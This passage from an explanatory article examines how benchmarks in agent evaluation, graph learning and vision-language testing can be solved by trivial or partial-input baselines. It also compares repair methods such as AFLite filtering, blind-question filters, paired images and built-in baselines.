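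The 35% doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse than doing nothing, because it may have passed different tasks. If it passed only tasks that require some action, it solved 35 of every 62 of those, or 56%, but if it passed only the impossible requests, it solved none of the tasks that require action. The total is compatible with any rate from 0% to 56% on those tasks, so the benchmark would have to report the two kinds of task separately.

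Repeating the test makes the problem worse. τ-bench also measures reliability by checking whether an agent passes the same task in all k attempts. The do-nothing agent scores 38% at every k, while any agent that sometimes makes mistakes scores lower as k rises. A second trivial agent, which prints the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because a few tasks only check whether certain text appears in the answer.

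τ-bench was one of ten benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves. Such flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 points. On BIRD, by contrast, the do-nothing agent scored 0%.

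### Why weak benchmarks persist

Researchers have known about many of these problems for years. In graph learning, Ritzert found that use of the older collection that includes Enzymes and Proteins is declining, but use of a group of small graphs that includes Cornell and Texas, on which an MLP often beats GNNs, is growing. This group appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five dataset groups he tracked, making it the second most used.

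The 2025 position paper on graph benchmarks by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues gives several reasons. Graphs usually represent some other kind of data, so graph learning has no obvious main domain, as computer vision has with photographs. Companies own many of the most useful graphs, such as social networks, and can't easily release them. Larger public datasets exist, but elaborate new architectures are hard to run on them, which is probably one reason researchers have given them less attention.

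Outdated baselines also keep weak benchmarks in use, because they make new models look better. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested this on PCQM4Mv2, a large dataset for predicting a property of molecules. Papers on graph transformers had reported errors of 0.083 to 0.091 and compared them with 0.120 for GINE, an ordinary GNN, using a figure from a 2021 competition. With new tuning and a larger network, GINE's error fell to 0.091, and extra structural features lowered it to 0.090, which closed about four-fifths of the gap to the best transformer. The transformers might also improve with more tuning, so the true gap remains uncertain.

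Ritzert's analysis of 885 papers suggests that outdated results are common. In 67.1% of the papers he could check, at least one method had a significantly better result on record elsewhere when the paper came out. For 38.5% of the outdated results, using the better figure would have brought the method at least halfway to the best known score. Outdated results were less common for the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard, so part of the problem may be that good results are hard to find.

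The 67.1% is probably somewhat too high. Ritzert compares each result with the best of many others and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the better results will be due to luck. The same method name can also cover quite different models. On Roman-Empire, one of the newer datasets, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues got 44.4% with a plain GCN, while an earlier paper had reported 73.7% for a GCN with extra layers. Of the individual results, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier figure.

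Small test sets also make scores noisy, so a benchmark keeps producing apparent records even when methods have not improved. If ten equally good methods each have a random error of about two points, the highest of their scores will be about three points above their true level on average.

### Does a product need both sources?

Someone who wants to sort research papers or products into categories may not care which source a model uses. If the new items resemble the benchmark's, a model that scores 95% from text alone is a good product, and probably cheaper to run than a GNN. The baseline result then shows the buyer that the links aren't worth paying for. This is a sound reason to use the simple model, but it doesn't support a paper's claim that its score comes from a new way of combining sources.

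It also assumes that the shortcut will still work outside the benchmark. A model that has learned the usual size of a dishwasher will often be right in a real kitchen too, so Brown and colleagues let a benchmark's designer decide whether to keep a question with such a bias. But a membership test that relies on dates would not work for finding copyrighted books in a model's training data, because it would flag almost every old book, whether or not the model was trained on it. Similarly, an airline could not use an agent that ignores every customer, even if that agent scores well on impossible requests.

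Whether a shortcut matters can also depend on who is using the prediction. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that describes the dispute over gene prediction as unsettled, recommends choosing metrics to fit the intended application. A laboratory that wants a rough forecast of what two genes will do together can add their separate effects without using a deep network. A laboratory looking for pairs whose joint effect differs from that sum can't use this method, because it assumes the effects always add.

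## How can a benchmark be repaired, and what does repair cost?

When a partial-input baseline solves much of a benchmark, the benchmark's designers can delete the items the baseline solves, add items that cancel the shortcut, or create new data that can't be solved from one input source alone. They can also leave the benchmark as it is and publish the baseline's score beside every model's.

### Deleting predictable items

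AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes items whose labels a simple classifier predicts too reliably. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to clean a set of pronoun puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on other language datasets and on images. It works in a loop:

1. Train a language model on a small random part of the dataset, use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, and discard the part it trained on.
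2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they reach a threshold. Then return to step 2.

The loop repeats because deleting items changes which of the remaining ones are predictable. It ends when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 62.6% after the full procedure and 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues instead deleted the same number of items in one pass with a single model.

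They also ran AFLite with three models in step 1. They trained and tested each model in the table on the version of SNLI named in its row. ESIM is an older, weaker network than BERT and RoBERTa.

| Version of SNLI | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with ESIM | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
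| Filtered with BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The filtered versions have fewer training items, but this explains little of the drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset as small as the last filtered version. More of the drop comes from the method, because AFLite deletes the items that are easiest to predict from RoBERTa's representation and then tests RoBERTa on the rest. Its classifiers also use both sentences, so they delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons along with those whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

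After AFLite filtering, the human error rate rose from 11.9% to 22.2%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items. It probably also keeps most of the mislabelled ones, because a wrong label is hard to predict.

Better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from HANS, a separate test of whether models rely on words shared by the two sentences. RoBERTa scored 94.1% on one kind of HANS item after training on a more lightly filtered SNLI with 182,000 items, compared with 88.4% after training on all 550,000 original items and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. Filtering also helped on two harder kinds of item, but accuracy stayed below 50%.

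### When a stronger model arrives

The version filtered with ESIM is hard for ESIM, but RoBERTa gets almost 79% of it right. SWAG, a 2018 dataset about choosing how a described scene continues, had the same problem more severely. A language model wrote its wrong endings, and the designers kept replacing those that a classifier could easily reject. BERT, released a few months later, did about as well as people on SWAG. HellaSwag then repeated the procedure with stronger models.

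Le Bras and colleagues also warn that models can learn to tell human writing from machine writing, which may explain how LLaMA-2 did well on HellaSwag when it saw only the endings.

### Blind filters for image benchmarks

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, which draws its questions from six older benchmarks. The designers ran eight language models on the questions without the images and dropped every question that more than two models answered correctly. Reviewers then chose 1,500 of the remaining questions by hand.

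The resulting benchmark draws unevenly on its six sources, so it isn't simply a cleaner version of them. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports 424 questions from SEEDBench but only 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) deleted questions under a stricter condition. Four language models answered each MMMU question ten times without the image, and the filter dropped a question only if at least three models were right in more than half of their runs. Yue and colleagues then sampled 60 questions from each of 30 subjects and raised the number of options from four to ten. In the process, experts rejected 70 of these questions, many of which had no clear connection to their image, leaving 1,730.

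GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, and 54.0% with ten options. Most of the drop came from the extra options, partly because they make lucky guesses less likely. Corrected for guessing, the last two scores are about 53% and 47%. With ten options, no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

The filter's effect didn't last. In the blind tests by Asadi and colleagues, which used four answer options, three newer models still answered 45–50% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly.

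Asadi and colleagues proposed a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a fixed group of models. Each model answers the benchmark without images, using its ordinary prompt, and B-Clean deletes every item that at least one model gets right. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted items, then deletes any remaining items that this model answers correctly.

These rules differ greatly in how many sound items they delete by accident. The next table gives the share each would delete from a four-option benchmark whose text contained no clues. It assumes that the models guess independently and that MMStar's models each answered an item once.

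| Filter | Deletes an item if | Deleted by luck |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | more than two of eight models are right | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro | at least three of four models are right in most of their ten runs | at most 5% |
| B-Clean with three models | any of the three is right | 58% |

Real models often share the same hunches. If they all guessed identically, each rule would delete 25%.

### What B-Clean leaves

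Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without its optional step, to three benchmarks. It deleted about three quarters of each. The scores are for models that see the images.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
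| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but the new gaps between them, 1.1 and 2.0 points, are well within sampling error for so few items. The clearest change is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Deleting questions that a model answered correctly by luck can produce such a result. Suppose every question in a four-option benchmark requires the image, and a model can answer 40% of the questions by looking at it. The model guesses on the rest, so it scores 55% with images and 25% without.

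Suppose we now delete every item that the model guessed right without the image. If the model repeats its old answers on the remaining items, it scores 40% with images and 0% without. The gap between the two scores has grown from 30 to 40 points, even though the benchmark was sound to begin with.

Asadi and colleagues note that B-Clean scores are comparable only among the models used in the filtering. One reason is that a model left out of the filtering would still get credit for its lucky guesses.

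Filters that delete items models answer correctly also raise the share of defective items among those that remain. To build MMGist, Yuan and colleagues first deleted the items that models could solve from the text alone, then those that nearly every model solved with the image. Of the 23,250 original items, 8,831 remained. Models and human reviewers then rejected 1,569 of these, or 18%, because of wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or unreliable scoring.

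The final 7,262 items rank 27 models almost exactly as the full pool does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The main benefit of MMGist is therefore that it tests models with fewer items and produces wider differences between their scores. Its mix of items also differs from the pool's, since it keeps 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but 15.7% of MMMU.

### Removing half of VSI-Bench

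Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to image benchmarks and called the result iterative bias pruning. The method scores questions using text-only models cross-validated on the test set, so it targets questions that a model can answer without the image. It deletes the highest-scoring batch, retrains the models on the remaining questions, and repeats until it reaches a deletion limit or no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

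They built the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, differently, using separate filters for each question type based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions (54%). The table shows the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on 10,000 questions from the same templates.

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
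|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Iterative bias pruning, 54% deleted | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | – | – | 12.4 |

The last row shows how much the gap varies by chance when the benchmark is cut to 2,362 questions, because random removal ignores which questions are guessable. Over ten random removals, the gap averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a gap of 16.7 is far outside the range expected by chance. The gap also stayed at 12.4 when random removal followed the filters' budget for each question type, so the changed mix of questions is unlikely to be the cause.

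Random removal can't detect the lucky-guess effect described for B-Clean, because it would leave that gap at 30 points while the useless filter raised it to 40. The VSI-Bench filters mostly avoid this problem because they use statistics of the correct answers rather than the tested model's own guesses.

The gain depends on the model. The gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, which specialises in spatial questions, but changed by less than one point for four of the seven models tested. Shortcuts also remain in the debiased version, where fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video by 11.7 points, compared with 18.8 on the original.

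On MMMU, pruning did no better than random removal. Brown and colleagues deleted the 100 questions on which a text-only model improved most after training on the rest of the test set. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 produced by 1,000 random removals of the same size. MMMU's questions seem to share few patterns that a model can learn, so a ranking of the questions designed to exclude prior knowledge is mostly noise.

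The experiment is a weak test, though. It deleted only 11% of the questions, and the same model's gap barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

The repair also changed what VSI-Bench measures. The filters deleted 85.7% of the medium relative-direction questions and 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 and 212 respectively. With 54 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the new version as a separate benchmark, not a replacement.

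Another designer might have deleted quite different questions by ranking them differently. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues compared the 200 questions that a language model ranked as most exploitable with the 1,000 that a random forest ranked highest. Only 68 questions were on both lists, and about 39 would be expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since only the language model's ranking subtracted what it could answer before training.

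### Pairs of images with different answers

Designers can also cancel a shortcut by adding items. In VQA, the first large visual question answering dataset, the right answer was "tennis" for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

*Yin and Yang* (2015) tried to balance the yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes by asking workers to edit a scene so that the answer to a given question flipped. The share of test items with no matching scene for the opposite answer fell from about 93% to about 20%. Some scenes were hard to change with the available clip art.

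Photographs are harder to edit, so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) created VQA 2.0 by having workers find a second, similar photograph for which the same question has a different answer. This added about 195,000 images for training, 93,000 for validation and 191,000 for testing, and the researchers had to collect new answers for all of them.

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it gets at most one of them right. Its accuracy could still reach 50% on a perfectly balanced dataset, and the question-only model's 44.3% on VQA 2.0 is consistent with this limit. Balancing makes a shortcut less useful, but a model can still use it to raise its ordinary accuracy.

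Scoring by pair removes that credit. If a model must be right on both images to earn a point, one that ignores the image scores zero. Pair scoring also lowers the scores of models that use the image. A model that is right on 80% of single images gets 64% of pairs right if its errors are independent. The number of scored units also halves, and one wrong reference answer invalidates a whole pair.

Akula and colleagues apply the same idea to graphs in their Twins datasets, which contain copies of one graph that differ only in where the node types are. Pairing is also limited as a test of understanding, because it would not remove a trivial code split between the two sources, like the code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI.

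Balancing also makes a dataset less realistic. Most bananas in kitchens are yellow, but a balanced set needs a banana of another colour for every yellow one. A model that relies partly on what bananas usually look like will be less accurate on the benchmark than in a kitchen.

### Building in the need for links

Katsman and colleagues built artificial graphs that a model using only node features can't solve. They generated a graph of 1,000 nodes, with an average of four links each, using the Watts–Strogatz model, a standard method for generating networks in which short paths connect most nodes. Each node's features are 1,000 random numbers unrelated to the graph. The task is link prediction, which means deciding whether two nodes are linked, given only some of the graph's links. The tuned MLP, which uses only the features, scored 49.1 ROC AUC, and the GCN, which also uses the links, scored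 54.7. Guessing gives 50.

A model needs the links to solve this dataset, but it doesn't need to combine them with the features, which contain no information. The GCN also scores so close to guessing that the dataset is of little use for comparing models, unless some other method does much better. A simple structure-only baseline, such as counting the neighbours that two nodes share, would help show how much there is to learn.

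Katsman and colleagues call the random features "quite extreme" and also made a more realistic family of datasets. They start from one node and work outwards, computing each new node's features as

features of node = γ × features of its parent + random noise

where the parent is the neighbour through which the procedure reached the node. With γ = 0, the features are noise again. As γ grows, linked nodes become more alike, and an MLP can detect a link by comparing two nodes' features. From γ = 0.6 upwards, the MLP scored about 60, higher than the GCN had scored on the version with random features. Making the features more realistic therefore brought back the problem that the artificial graphs were meant to solve.

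For a dataset to require both features and links, each would have to be uninformative or incomplete alone, and a model would have to succeed when given both.

They also recommend several real datasets for link prediction. On Musae-Facebook, the MLP scored 50.3 and the GCN 90.6, and on two graphs of Twitch users the GCN led by about 25 points. These leads show that the links help, as expected when the task is to predict links. Testing whether the features add anything would require a structure-only baseline.

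### Keeping every item

Publishing partial-input scores avoids most of these drawbacks. The benchmark keeps its size and mix of questions, old results remain comparable, and the choice of questions doesn't depend on a filter model. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, reporting scores with and without video gives readers much the same warning as deleting half the questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without images for image benchmarks in general.

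The MMStar paper proposes two such numbers. Multi-modal gain is another name for the vision-blind gap. Multi-modal leakage is how far a vision model's score without images exceeds the score of the language model it was built on. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without, while its underlying language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. The gain is 1.2 points and the leakage is 17.9 points.

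*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* interprets leakage as a sign that a model saw test items during its training on images and text. But Mixtral's score rose to 35.1% when the prompt included two examples, which reduce refusals and show the answer format. About half of the 17.9 points may therefore not come from leaked questions.

But the total score still includes the items that a baseline can solve, which makes it a weaker measure of the capability. Designers can reduce this problem by also publishing a list of the flagged items, so that anyone can compute the score with and without them. Gururangan and colleagues did something similar when they split SNLI's test set into items that a hypothesis-only model classified correctly and items that it got wrong.

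In graph learning, some recent benchmark collections include partial-input baselines from the start. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers 38 datasets with fixed splits and tuning scripts. Its baselines include an MLP and DeepSets, which pools information from all nodes. Both ignore the links between nodes.

One task is to predict how much response users of the social network Bluesky will get to future posts, given their past posts and a graph of who interacted with whom. On the graph of quotes, the results include:

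| Model | Average error | Rank correlation for replies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, no links | 0.784 | 0.176 |
| Plain GNN | 0.768 | 0.192 |
| GatedGCN+ | 0.734 | 0.356 |

Comparison with the MLP baseline shows that a plain GNN gains only a little from the links. GatedGCN+, an enhanced GNN, has twice the MLP's rank correlation, but the MLP might also improve with comparable enhancements. The comparison also lacks a model that uses only the links, so it can't show how much the posts add.

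In another GraphBench task, the model predicts the size of the largest set of nodes with no links between them. The graphs have no node features, so the task needs links by design. On one set of large graphs, the average error was 1.44 for the MLP, 2.13 for GIN and 0.015 for an enhanced GCN. If GIN had been the only GNN tested, the links would have seemed useless.

The results for electronic circuits and weather forecasts include no model that ignores the links. The weather model beats a forecast of no change on every variable, but that doesn't show whether it needs the graph. Stoll and colleagues note that the weather grid is so regular that its links alone provide little information, so an MLP applied to each location would be an especially useful comparison there.

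Bazhenov and Platonov's GraphLand includes decision trees that use both sources without a GNN.

Ritzert adds baselines to published results. His leaderboard has a page for each paper. If the paper left out an MLP or a GCN, the page shows results for them from other papers, together with the three best known scores. This requires no extra work from the original researchers and works for old datasets as well as new ones. The main weakness is that the borrowed scores may come from a different evaluation protocol, which can make the comparison very misleading, as the MLP and GCN scores for Amazon Computers and PubMed show. Ritzert's software checks for obvious mismatches, but he acknowledges that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.
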